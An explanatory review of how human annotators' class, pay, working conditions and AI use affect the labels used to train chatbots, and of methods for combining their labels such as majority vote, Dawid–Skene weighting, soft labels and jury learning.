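Maurer and colleagues did include baselines and considered all the characteristics together. They found no general effect of income or education in part of the same hate-speech corpus, and no general effect of education in POPQUORN. In the hate-speech corpus, education mattered only in how people responded to hedging words, which express uncertainty. But the selection rules left only 1,385 of the corpus's annotators. If incomes were distributed as in the full dataset, only about 20 of them earned more than $200,000. The analysis is fairly good evidence against a large difference between people on low and middle incomes, but it provides almost no evidence about the rich.

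*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covers more of the world and uses self-placement instead of income. The researchers recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions, with at least 500 in each region. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 English-language comments on a five-point scale. Most of the comments had divided earlier annotators or mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half relied on their own. The researchers excluded anyone who failed one of five checks that used plainly inoffensive comments.

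Participants also reported their own social position. Davani and colleagues collected this because it might distort comparisons between countries, for example if one country's participants were mostly well-off, but they left the analysis to others. They did not analyse caste or other divisions specific to one region.

The dataset can show whether poorer people are stricter overall, but not which individual comments divide the classes. With the same standard deviations as before, and participants divided evenly into three classes, the standard error of a difference between two classes would be about 0.02 points. Within a single country, which has about 200 participants on average, it would be about 0.09, small enough to detect a gap of a quarter of a point. For a single comment, which has only about ten ratings from each class, it would be nearly half a point.

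When Maurer and colleagues analysed D3CODE, socioeconomic status (SES) mattered only in combination with other factors, such as living in Egypt or China, or features of the text. These combinations are hard to interpret, partly because the same rung of the social ladder means different things in different countries. The sample may also have hidden some differences. Annotators had to report that they read and wrote English well, and in many of the 21 countries such people are likely to be better educated and better off than average. A study in local languages would reach more of the people this requirement excluded.

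### Users and speakers are not raters

Class clearly affects what people ask chatbots, which is easy to confuse with an effect on how they rate the answers. Bassignana and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States and collected 6,482 of their recent prompts. They counted people on rungs 1 to 3 of the ladder as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle class and 8 to 10 as upper class. Most people in the first large round were middle class, so the researchers recruited another 380 from the two ends of the ladder.

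Upper-class participants used chatbots more often than lower-class participants, and more for work, writing and coding. Lower-class participants used them more for brainstorming, general conversation and general knowledge questions. Prompts averaged 27.0 words among lower-class participants, 22.3 among middle-class participants and 18.4 among upper-class participants. When people asked about money, a typical lower-class prompt was "What is the best way to reduce my debt", while upper-class participants asked about investing and cryptocurrency.

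Other differences were slight. On a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), the average concreteness of the words in prompts ranged from 2.57 for the upper class to 2.66 for the lower class. A simple classifier scored only 39 out of 100 at identifying the writer's class, when guessing in proportion to the size of each class would score about 33. The researchers had suspected that the classes' prompts would be easy to tell apart. Expressions that treat the chatbot like a person, such as "hello" and "thank you", appeared in 6.3% of lower-class prompts and 4.3% of upper-class ones. The abstract links such expressions with lower SES, but the difference was not statistically significant.

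This survey shows that a company that trains its chatbot mostly on richer users' prompts will train it on few questions about debt, whoever its raters are. The company can correct this by collecting prompts from a wider range of users. Nobody in the survey rated an answer, so it doesn't show whether a rater who has been in debt would prefer a different answer to the question about debt. The company would need to change its raters only if they would. They might well, since a rater who has always had savings might reward the suggestion to hire a financial adviser, while someone who has struggled to pay rent might see it as useless.

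Bassignana and colleagues observe that many of the tasks richer users favour, such as mathematics and summarising, can be tested against known correct answers, while evaluating the tasks poorer users favour depends more on human preferences. Any class bias among raters would therefore affect poorer users' requests more.

Differences among speakers are a separate issue from differences among annotators. In *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) tested language software on 95,000 lines of dialogue from 19 films and television series, including *The Wire* and *The Crown*. In the American series, speech-recognition programs made fewer errors for higher-class characters and for white characters. The speakers were actors reading scripts, and the researchers assigned each show's class themselves, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real speech. If it does, developers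 mainly need more recordings of working-class speakers. The transcribers' class matters only if some of them mishear the accent.

### Where class is likely to matter

There is too little evidence to settle which tasks class affects, but there is good reason to expect that it affects some. People's own experience of money is relevant when they judge whether a theft is excusable, advice is affordable or a remark about people on benefits is insulting. It may also affect what they recognise. An annotator who has cooked only on a modern stove might not know that an arrangement of bricks in a photograph of someone's kitchen is also a stove. Familiarity seems to matter across countries. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) cites research in which image software misclassified bridegrooms from Pakistan more often than those from the United States,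 a failure linked to training images that came from too few parts of the world.

Class is much less likely to matter when annotators mark whether a photograph contains a dog or a sentence mentions a date. Education could affect tasks that require difficult reading, but that would be a difference in skill, which a developer can test directly. Low income is not a sign of poor work either. Cercas Curry and colleagues cite a project in which low-income workers supplied good-quality speech data.

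Low- and middle-income people probably don't differ greatly in their general ratings of offensiveness, at least among Americans who do online annotation work. A developer who suspects a difference on a particular task can test it with a pilot study, and should recruit equal numbers from each class because that gives the most precise comparison for a given number of people. The final labels may need a different mix of annotators. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga distinguish between groups with equal numbers from each category, groups that match the population, and groups that give extra weight to historically excluded people. Annotators should match the public if the aim is to estimate what the public thinks of a comment, but it makes more sense to hire more poor people than their share of the population if the aim is to find insults that only they would notice.

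## How do pay and working conditions affect the labels?

Pay and working conditions can give annotators reasons to rush, to guess what a checker wants, or to hand the task to a chatbot. Most of the evidence that this changes the labels used to train chatbots comes from the annotators' own accounts. Researchers have better data on how often online workers use AI, and workers on one large platform use it far less often than early estimates suggested.

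### Who does the work, and on what terms

AI companies buy much of this work through platforms that recruit and manage contractors, such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 (Bianet). *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, and *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports $100 an hour or more for specialised professionals. A researcher writing for the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, found that specialists in rich countries could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, but that these tasks were rare. Most of the workers interviewed did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, for as little as A$6 a day.

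The contracts offer little job security. Katya, the writer who joined Mercor after AI took over much of her field, had to pass a background check and install monitoring software. According to 科技迷M, Mercor paused her first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. It sent her next offer on a Sunday evening and held an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed. She worked until she had to sleep because she was afraid of losing this job too.

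Larger projects can end just as suddenly. Business Insider's report *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* says Mercor closed Musen, a project for Meta that employed more than 5,000 people at its peak. Mercor then offered the contractors a similar project at $16 an hour, $5 less than Musen had paid. Several said they had expected Musen to last until the end of the year. Mercor called the information "inaccurate" without saying which details it disputed, and stressed that its work is temporary and tied to projects.

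The Pulitzer Center (2025) counted more than 5,770 job advertisements from the platform Mindrift in about four months of 2025, but many people who had already joined said they went weeks or months without a task. Vendors can also fail. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reports that the annotation company Sama is winding down.

### A survey of American data workers

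The most detailed figures on conditions in the United States come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). The union and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them.

The publishers have a stake in the results, because the union represents workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and the report calls for collective bargaining. According to Slashdot's summary of a WIRED investigation, some raters at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had tried to unionise earlier that year, and two had filed a complaint alleging unfair dismissal. The survey also reached people through social media and worker networks, so those with grievances may have been more likely to answer. Its percentages are not reliable estimates for all American data workers, and some don't quite match each other. For example, the share of independent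 contractors is 23% in one place and 19% in another.

Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. But 66% also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for it. At the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours a week reduce the real rate to about $13.60 an hour, and eight reduce it to about $11.75. Just over half received no pay for project qualification tests, and 26% received none for training. Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, usually without pay.

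These workers seem to depend on the job more than some others do. In the survey, 45% had no other job, whereas a study of European data workers described in WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* classed only about 8% as relying on data work for their main income. Workers who can't afford to be suspended have more reason to give whatever answer seems safest.

### Pay that rewards speed

Many vendors set an average estimated time for each kind of task. More than half of the respondents who worked under such limits thought the limits were often too short to do the task accurately. A rater at Telus, another Google contractor, described being paid for only five minutes to check YouTube videos that could last three hours. At a rate of $14 an hour, a rater who spends ten minutes on a task paid as five earns $7 an hour.

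Payment per task creates the same pressure. Suppose a task pays w dollars and takes t minutes. The annotator makes errors on a share e of tasks, and the vendor checks a share c of all tasks and refuses to pay for any errors it finds. Then:

hourly pay = (60 / t) × w × (1 − c × e)

Suppose a vendor pays $1 per task but nothing for tasks it finds were done wrong. A careful annotator takes ten minutes per task and gets 5% wrong, while a hasty one takes four minutes and gets 20% wrong. If the vendor checks a tenth of the tasks, the careful annotator earns $5.97 an hour and the hasty one $14.70. Even if the vendor checks every task, the hasty annotator earns more than twice as much ($12.00 against $5.70). Refusing to pay for errors is not enough to make careful work worthwhile. The vendor has to threaten a worse penalty, such as suspension, or pay for the time that careful work takes.

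The survey's evidence on this point comes from respondents' own accounts. It didn't compare labels made under different time limits, which would require randomly assigning the limits and giving everyone the same items. More than 60% of respondents said they sometimes skipped a task or passed it on because the time was too short. If they mostly skip long and difficult items, the finished dataset will contain too few such items, and checking the accuracy of its labels won't reveal the shortage.

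### Grading that rewards guessing

Only 14% of respondents said their employer had made completely clear what they had to do to remain in good standing. One former Outlier worker, an expert in business, described being marked down by a reviewer who had no such expertise. Managers often advised people to raise their average by completing more tasks, rather than dealing properly with their appeals. The same worker complained that the projects were "subjective but they like to say it is objective".

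Suppose a vendor grades annotators by how often their labels match a colleague's. An annotator who finds a comment toxic, but expects only 30% of colleagues to agree, has a 30% chance of matching if they label it toxic and a 70% chance if they lie. If the grade determines who gets more work, annotators who answer honestly can end up with less of it. The dishonest answers will also raise agreement, so the labels will look better than they are. When the vendor keeps its grading secret, annotators have to guess what it rewards, and they may guess differently.

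The survey shows that workers find the grading confusing, but not how often they change an answer because of it. The evidence that poor instructions affect the labels is stronger. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, annotators agreed far more often when they had detailed guidelines than when they had only a short definition. Many data workers seem to get guidance closer to the short definition. Only 13% of respondents said they always had adequate training for the tasks they received, and one fact checker in Florida described instructions that were revised three or four times in quick succession.

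Google also changed its advice to raters in late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. It had encouraged them to skip content they lacked the expertise to judge, but under the new policy they were to rate the parts they understood. As a result, every answer gets a rating, including those the rater only partly understands.

### Fatigue and distressing material

Employers had asked 70% of the surveyed workers to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 11% said they would lose their jobs if they refused. Employers gave 62% no mental health support, and only 1% had a limit on the time they spent on such content. One Telus worker described seeing videos of people dying and of cats being tortured, and feared that opting out would leave them with no tasks.

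The problem is older than the current boom in expert work. TheWrap reports that Sama moved an annotator named Mathenge from labelling images for self-driving cars to labelling disturbing texts for OpenAI's models. OpenAI told TheWrap it believed it was paying $12.50 an hour for Sama's contractors.

The harm to these workers matters whether or not it affects the data. Its effect on labels is hard to predict. An annotator might skim a description of abuse to avoid taking it in, and so miss a detail. Another might grow used to violence and start marking milder threats as harmless. The testimony is about workers' health and provides little evidence about their accuracy. A vendor could test for an effect by giving annotators the same items, ideally harmless ones, at the beginning and end of a shift and checking whether the labels change.

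### Contractors who hand the work to AI

An annotator under pressure can also use a chatbot to do the work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One of the three said this happened "all the time" and that using AI was the quickest way to get dismissed.

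An internal document tells reviewers how to look for AI use. They must not use detection software such as GPTZero, which the document calls unreliable, or use AI in their own work, including Grammarly and AI translation. They are supposed to judge the overall pattern of signs, such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast work, instead of relying on a single clue. Reviewers must not tell contractors why they suspect them, because that would make AI use easier to hide. In related Slack channels, people post examples and ask whether they are AI-generated, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes.

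One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The contractor had needed "a little boost" and had found no joy in the job. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it invests heavily in detection and immediately removes confirmed violators.

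The ban is meant to ensure that OpenAI gets the human judgements it pays for. If a rater uses ChatGPT to choose the better of two ChatGPT answers, OpenAI gets its own model's output instead.

### How common is AI use?

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that crowd workers asked to summarise abstracts of medical papers used AI for 33–46% of the summaries. The estimate combined records of the workers' keystrokes with a program trained to recognise AI-written text.

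*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower rate by observing AI use directly. The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used the chatbot at least weekly and took part in studies on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. They matched the timing and content of the chats to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of these submissions, with no detectable rise over time. About 68% of the participants had used it at least once, but the 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

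The two results are compatible because summarising a difficult text is the sort of job people give a chatbot, while many studies on Prolific ask for quick choices or opinions. The 1% figure may be too low, because most participants also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see, or too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT regularly. It also can't be applied to OpenAI's contractors, who write long critiques and model answers. That work is more like the summarising task, so their rate could well be higher.

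Submissions with higher rewards were more likely to involve ChatGPT, even after the researchers controlled for their length. This is only a correlation, and better-paid studies may be harder, but it is a reason to doubt that raising pay alone would solve the problem.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) repeated the summarising task on Prolific with 720 people and tested several ways to discourage AI use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues summarise this line of research in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). They say that measures such as explicit instructions, blocking copy and paste, and showing the text as an image can reduce AI use but don't eliminate it.

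### Choosing the worst answer on purpose

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies and felt guilty about the job, told Cox they sabotaged it by choosing between answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating prompts too.

It is reasonable to doubt that a few saboteurs would do much harm if several people rate each pair of answers. Suppose honest raters pick the better answer 75% of the time and saboteurs pick it only 25% of the time. If one rater in a hundred is a saboteur, the overall share of correct choices falls from 75% to 74.5%. But if only one person rates each pair, no other ratings can outweigh a saboteur's choices, and a saboteur who specialises in one subject could do real damage there.

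Someone who always picks the worst answer is fairly easy to catch, because their choices match other raters' less often than chance. Someone who picks at random is harder to catch, because they look much like an honest rater with poor judgement. One anonymous account isn't enough to show how common either habit is.

### How quality controls fail

Vendors often mix test questions with known answers into the ordinary work and remove people who get too many wrong. The Wikipedia project required 70% accuracy. Suppose a test has ten comments, six clear and four disputed, and the gold labels follow the majority view. An annotator who gets the clear ones right but holds the minority view on the other four will score 60% and lose the job. Someone who marks everything "not toxic" without reading will keep the job if seven of the ten gold labels are "not toxic".

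Removing honest dissenters also makes the data look better. If 30 of 100 competent annotators find a kind of joke offensive and the test removes all of them, the remaining 70 will agree perfectly. Developers can avoid this by testing annotators only on clear items, as D3CODE did with plainly inoffensive comments. Such a test identifies careless annotators but doesn't show who has good judgement on hard items.

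Attention checks are simpler still, asking for something any attentive person can do, such as choosing a specified answer. They catch people who aren't reading, but a chatbot processes all the text it is given, and Velutharambath and colleagues cite evidence that AI-written responses can pass standard checks.

Duplicate labelling, in which several people label the same item, exposes random slips but is poor at catching mistakes that annotators share. Two annotators who paste an item into the same chatbot will probably agree, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A vendor that treats whoever disagrees with the majority as wrong will again penalise sincere minority views. Statistical methods that give less weight to annotators who often disagree can do the same.

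A second reviewer can consider an annotator's reasons, but may know less than the annotator, as the business expert at Outlier found. When reviewers look for AI use, the share of their accusations that are false depends on how common AI use is, which a vendor may not know. Suppose they catch 80% of AI-assisted work and wrongly flag 5% of honest work. If 1% of 10,000 submissions involve AI, they will flag 80 of those and 495 honest ones, so about 86% of their accusations will be false. If 30% involve AI, about 13% of their accusations will be false.

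Looking for a pattern across many tasks helps only if the mistakes are independent. They aren't when a contractor naturally writes with a lot of dashes, because that habit will arouse suspicion every time. Speed is also an ambiguous sign, since the annotators in the study by Markiewicz and colleagues became faster with practice. Because reviewers don't explain their suspicions, a contractor who has done nothing wrong has little chance to answer them.

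Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 44 had seen signs of AI use in written answers they had collected from crowd workers. Of those 44, 64% had relied on an AI-like writing style to detect it, and 39% had rejected submissions. The paper warns against penalising workers on such unreliable signals. Nine of the 155 researchers reported using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

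Other researchers rarely penalise AI use. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers on Prolific approved payment for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions. This included all 60 submissions that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI. Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended answers, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Since a few people accounted for most of the AI use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across many studies. This should work better than judging single answers, provided the evidence is more reliable than writing style.

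Vendors also check who their annotators are, and these checks can fail too. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for Outlier, Prolific and similar platforms. Outlier bases pay on what is customary in each country, so a person in a low-wage country can earn more by working through a European account. Even if the buyer does the job just as well, the developer will record the labels as a European's, and any comparison of annotators by country will be wrong.

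## How are several people's labels combined, and what is lost?

Most projects that collect several labels for an item combine them into one, which is called aggregation. The usual method is majority vote. Aggregation removes many random mistakes, but it can also remove what only a few annotators noticed, and nobody can recover that from the combined label.

### Majority vote

Of the 135 hate-speech datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 48 use a simple majority to choose the gold label. For another 27, researchers settled disputes by bringing in extra annotators, and for eight they did so by holding meetings. Nine datasets leave out disputed items, which makes the remaining labels look cleaner, but a hate-speech filter will still have to classify similar comments.

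Majority vote works well when most annotators are right and their mistakes are independent, but it overrules a minority that knows more. If only 20% of people recognise a coded slur in a comment and everyone else finds the comment harmless, a random panel of five will reach a majority for "toxic" only about 6% of the time. Adding annotators makes this worse, and a panel of eleven will do so only about 1% of the time. At least one person will recognise the slur in about two-thirds of the panels of five, but the gold label usually won't record it. A model trained on these labels learns to treat the slur as harmless, and a test set labelled the same way will score that as correct.

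A developer could instead call a comment toxic if even one of the five annotators does. This would catch the slur 67% of the time. But if each annotator wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments, this rule would label about 23% of harmless comments toxic.

Majority vote misrepresents annotators' opinions most when items are disputed. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) compared several aggregation rules on two datasets of sexist posts, including a rule that picks the label the fewest annotators chose. Majority vote captured opinions well when the sexism was clear and annotators mostly agreed.

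### Whose labels the majority drops

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how well majority labels represent individual annotators. For eight labelling tasks from three datasets, covering hate speech, sentiment and emotion, they calculated Cohen's kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels for the same texts. Agreement was fairly even across annotators for "joy", but 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 for "disgust". About a third of the 1,481 sentiment annotators also agreed very little with the majority.

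Some of these low scores are probably noise. The researchers accept that an annotator may have been careless. Kappa also tends to be low for rare labels, and "disgust" may well be rare in a dataset with 28 emotions. Because each sentiment annotator labelled only about 40 texts, chance alone would give the kappas a standard deviation of roughly 0.15. The actual standard deviation was about 0.26, so some annotators probably did differ from the majority much more than others.

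The sentiment dataset also recorded annotators' race, gender and politics. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority labels, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators. The differences by gender and politics were not statistically significant.

The reported p-value of 0.03 overstates the evidence for the racial gap. The statistical test used about 2,390 data points, but the dataset has only 1,481 annotators, so the test may have counted some people more than once. The gap is also small, about a fifth of the standard deviation within each group. The study is a good reason to check whether aggregation drops one group's views more than another's, but it doesn't show that this generally happens.

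### The Dawid–Skene method

Majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate how reliable each annotator is and weight their labels accordingly, without any gold labels to check against. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), which presents a quicker version, notes that many researchers still use the original as a baseline. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips labelled for how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated the viewer seems, used the method to choose its gold labels. For toxic comments, the steps are:

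1. Guess the correct label for every comment, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and estimate each annotator's error pattern, meaning how often they say "toxic" about toxic comments and how often they say it about harmless ones.
3. Use the error patterns to recalculate how likely each comment is to be toxic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The third step can overturn a majority. Suppose that half of all comments are toxic. One annotator, who labels 90% of comments correctly, calls a comment toxic. Two others, who are right 60% of the time, call it harmless. If the comment is toxic, the first annotator is right and the other two are wrong. If it is harmless, the reverse is true. The method compares the two possibilities:

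toxic: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072

not toxic: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

The probability that the comment is toxic is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018), or 80%, although two of the three annotators said it wasn't. The annotator with 90% accuracy would outweigh even five annotators with 60% accuracy who all chose the opposite label. The result also depends on how common toxic comments are, which the method estimates along with the error patterns. If only 10% of comments were toxic, the same three labels would give a probability of 31%.

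The method estimates two error rates for each annotator because a person may often make one kind of error and rarely the other. If an annotator misses half of all toxic comments but almost never flags a harmless one, their "toxic" label is strong evidence and their "not toxic" label is weak evidence.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the Dawid–Skene method in a simulation with twelve annotators, two of whom were deliberately unreliable. With three labels per item, the method recovered 88.2% of the true labels, compared with 81.2% for majority vote. Much of this 7-point advantage came from the two unreliable annotators, because the method can learn to reverse the answers of someone who is wrong more often than chance. Without those two annotators, the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. The advantage grew to between 8.7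 and 10.8 points when annotators missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms.

### When dissent looks like error

The simulation had a true label for every item, and the method assumes that real data do too. It also assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent given the true label. Both assumptions fail when a group of annotators shares an unusual view.

Suppose that, of 100 comments, 40 are obviously toxic, 40 are obviously harmless, and 20 contain the coded slur. Most annotators don't recognise the slur, so the first step provisionally labels those 20 comments harmless. In the second step, the annotators who do recognise it appear to raise false alarms on 20 of 60 harmless comments, or a third of them. The third step therefore gives their "toxic" labels less weight, which makes the 20 comments seem even more likely to be harmless.

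The result can be worse than a majority vote. Suppose two of these annotators and one other person label the same comment containing the slur, and only the first two call it toxic. A majority vote would record the comment as toxic. But if the method has estimated that all three annotators catch 95% of toxic comments and that the third person wrongly flags only 2% of harmless ones, it will put the probability that this comment is toxic at 22%. It treats the agreement between the first two as a coincidence between unreliable people, when they agree because they both know what the word means.

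Related methods have the same weakness. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) used simulations to test a method that extends this kind of weighting to more complex labels. The method judges reliability by consensus, so its estimates of annotators' errors were less accurate when unreliable annotators greatly outnumbered reliable ones. Most annotators are also unreliable on the coded slur.

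Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, looked for the same problem in real data. They tested three ways of scoring annotators' reliability, including MACE, which descends from the Dawid–Skene method and which Pei and Jurgens had used to exclude annotators from POPQUORN. The two datasets they used still contained labels from known spammers, people whom earlier quality checks had caught giving careless or dishonest answers. In one, 123 annotators, including 19 spammers, judged harmful language. The other was a survey of 207 crowd workers, including 40 spammers.

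When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring annotators first, many of those removed were genuine annotators who disagreed with the others, not spammers. In the survey of crowd workers, no method classified people better than keeping everyone. In the harmful-language data, MACE and a kappa-based filter helped a little when they removed no more than about 4% of annotators. Beyond about 5%, every method moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators.

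Part of the reason is that these methods target the wrong behaviour. Most spammers' labels looked much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. A filter based on agreement, like test questions with known answers, can therefore keep spammers and remove thoughtful dissenters. The 5% limit is a rough guide because it comes from only two datasets, but it is a good reason not to remove annotators for disagreement alone.

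### Training on soft labels

A developer can train a model on the proportions of annotators' answers instead of choosing one label. If three of five annotators call a comment toxic, its soft label is 60% toxic and 40% not toxic.

Training needs a measure of how far the model's prediction is from its target. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p_c log q_c

Here p_c is the share of annotators who chose label c, q_c is the model's probability for that label, and the sum runs over all the labels. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. For the comment with the 60–40 split, a model that predicts 60% toxic has a loss of 0.67, while one that predicts 95% has a loss of 1.23. If the developer had reduced the five answers to the majority label "toxic", the losses would be 0.51 and 0.05. Training on the majority label therefore pushes the model to be nearly certain about a comment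 that annotators disagreed on.

Developers can use soft labels without special software. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes a method that draws one ordinary label at random each time a comment comes up in training, in proportion to the annotators' answers. If 60% of annotators called a comment toxic, it is labeled "toxic" in about 60% of passes through the data, and the training objective is the same on average as with the soft label.

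*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets. It measured accuracy and divergence, the gap between the probability the model gives each label and the share of annotators who chose it.

| Dataset | Labels per item | Accuracy: majority / soft | Divergence: majority / soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (natural language inference) | 100 | 51.8% / 55.3% | 0.367 / 0.319 |
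| CIFAR-10H-Hard (ambiguous photographs) | 50 | 78.5% / 78.1% | 0.596 / 0.406 |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 6.7 | 52.0% / 52.0% | 0.430 / 0.361 |

Soft labels reduced the divergence on all three datasets. They improved accuracy on ChaosNLI and made no significant difference to it on the other two. The paper reports an average reduction in divergence of 32%, but the figures in its table give reductions of 13%, 32% and 16%, which average about 20%. A model trained to match annotators' proportions is expected to match them better, so the more useful result is that accuracy did not fall significantly, even with fewer than seven labels per item.

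When researchers collect new labels to make soft ones, the new labels may also change which answer has the majority, so a gain in accuracy can come from that change rather than from the use of soft labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separated the two effects and found that the main benefit of soft labels was in calibration rather than accuracy. Calibration here means how well the model's confidence matched people's disagreement.

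For the coded slur, a soft label is a limited improvement. On average it will record that 20% of annotators found the comment toxic, but with only five annotators the recorded share will often be 0% or 40%. A filter that removes comments with scores above 50% will still leave this one up. The label also doesn't show whether the dissenters were careless or were the only people who understood the word.

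### Predicting each annotator

A model can also learn to predict each annotator's labels separately. Orlikowski and colleagues used a model in which one shared part processes the text and each annotator has a separate output layer, trained only on that person's labels. The developer can then average the predictions, take a majority vote, or check which annotators are predicted to disagree.

Models that predict individual annotators' labels work less well when each person has supplied only a few, and researchers disagree about what helps. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), a model that used only the text missed individual ratings by 0.87 points on average. Adding each annotator's identity did not reduce the error (0.88), but adding demographic information reduced it to 0.77.

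The apparent benefit of modelling individuals also depends on the text encoder, the component that turns words into numbers. Zhang and Çöltekin compared their demographic model with one trained on majority labels. With one encoder, their model scored an F1 of 0.725 for predicting individual labels on hate speech, and the majority-label model scored 0.415. With two other common encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, their model scored about 0.71 and the majority-label model about 0.70. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from how badly the majority-label model worked with the first encoder. On toxic comments, a gap of about 0.03 remained with BERT and RoBERTa.

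### Jury learning

A website with predictions for every annotator still has to decide whose predictions to follow. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer make that choice openly by specifying who should sit on a jury, usually of twelve people, such as six women and six men. For each new comment, a model predicts the rating that each suitable annotator in the training data would give. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the ratings within each one, and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict. The juries do not deliberate, and no real person sees the comment.

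The developer can also vary the jury by topic, for instance by adding Black jurors for comments about race. The program can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse any given verdict, which shows how much the verdict depends on who is on the jury.

Gordon and colleagues trained the model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five annotators from a pool of 17,280. An ordinary classifier missed individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 points on average. A version of the jury model given the annotators' groups but not their identities missed by 0.81, and the full version, given both, missed by 0.61. Identifying the individual annotators therefore helped a great deal in this study, unlike in *When the Majority is Wrong*. The improvement was largest where the ordinary classifier had been worst. The full jury model reduced the error from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black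 annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the juries. On average, these had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors in the original data and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. Their verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on about 14% of comments, which tended to be ones that annotators had disagreed about.

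It isn't clear how many of those decisions changed because of the jurors, since the comparison changed both the panel and the model. The jury model would probably have disagreed with the ordinary classifier on some comments even with a jury that matched the original annotators. Running the jury model with such a jury would have separated the two effects.

Jury learning could solve the problem of the coded slur. If 80% of the community it targets recognise the slur, most members of a five-person panel from that community will label it toxic about 94% of the time. The model can predict this only if its training data includes similar comments labelled by enough annotators from the community. Members of a community can also disagree sharply, as they did about reclaimed slurs, so even a well-chosen jury will overrule some of the people it is supposed to represent.

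Gordon and colleagues point out other risks. A developer can choose a prejudiced jury, by accident or on purpose. A company may blame the jury for a decision that is still the company's responsibility. The method also needs private details about annotators, such as their sexual orientation, which someone might extract. They recommend that companies publish the make-up of their juries, so that users can at least argue about it.

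### Which method performs best?

How well a model appears to perform depends on what researchers measure. If 60% of annotators call a comment toxic, a model that gives it a 100% chance of being toxic matches the majority label, but it predicts the proportions badly and mispredicts the labels of 40% of the annotators. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity classifier whose score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the evaluation included annotators outside the majority. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

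The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), compared methods on the same four datasets, which covered sarcasm, irony in nine languages, paraphrases and natural language inference. Fifteen teams took part. One task was to predict the proportion of annotators who gave each answer to an item, and the other was to predict each annotator's answer.

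The organisers stopped scoring the proportions by cross-entropy, which earlier research had found to behave oddly as a test score. For labels without an order, they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. If the annotators split 60–40 and a model predicts 90–10, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. For rating scales, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are, so predicting a 5 when annotators said 6 gives a smaller distance than predicting a 1.

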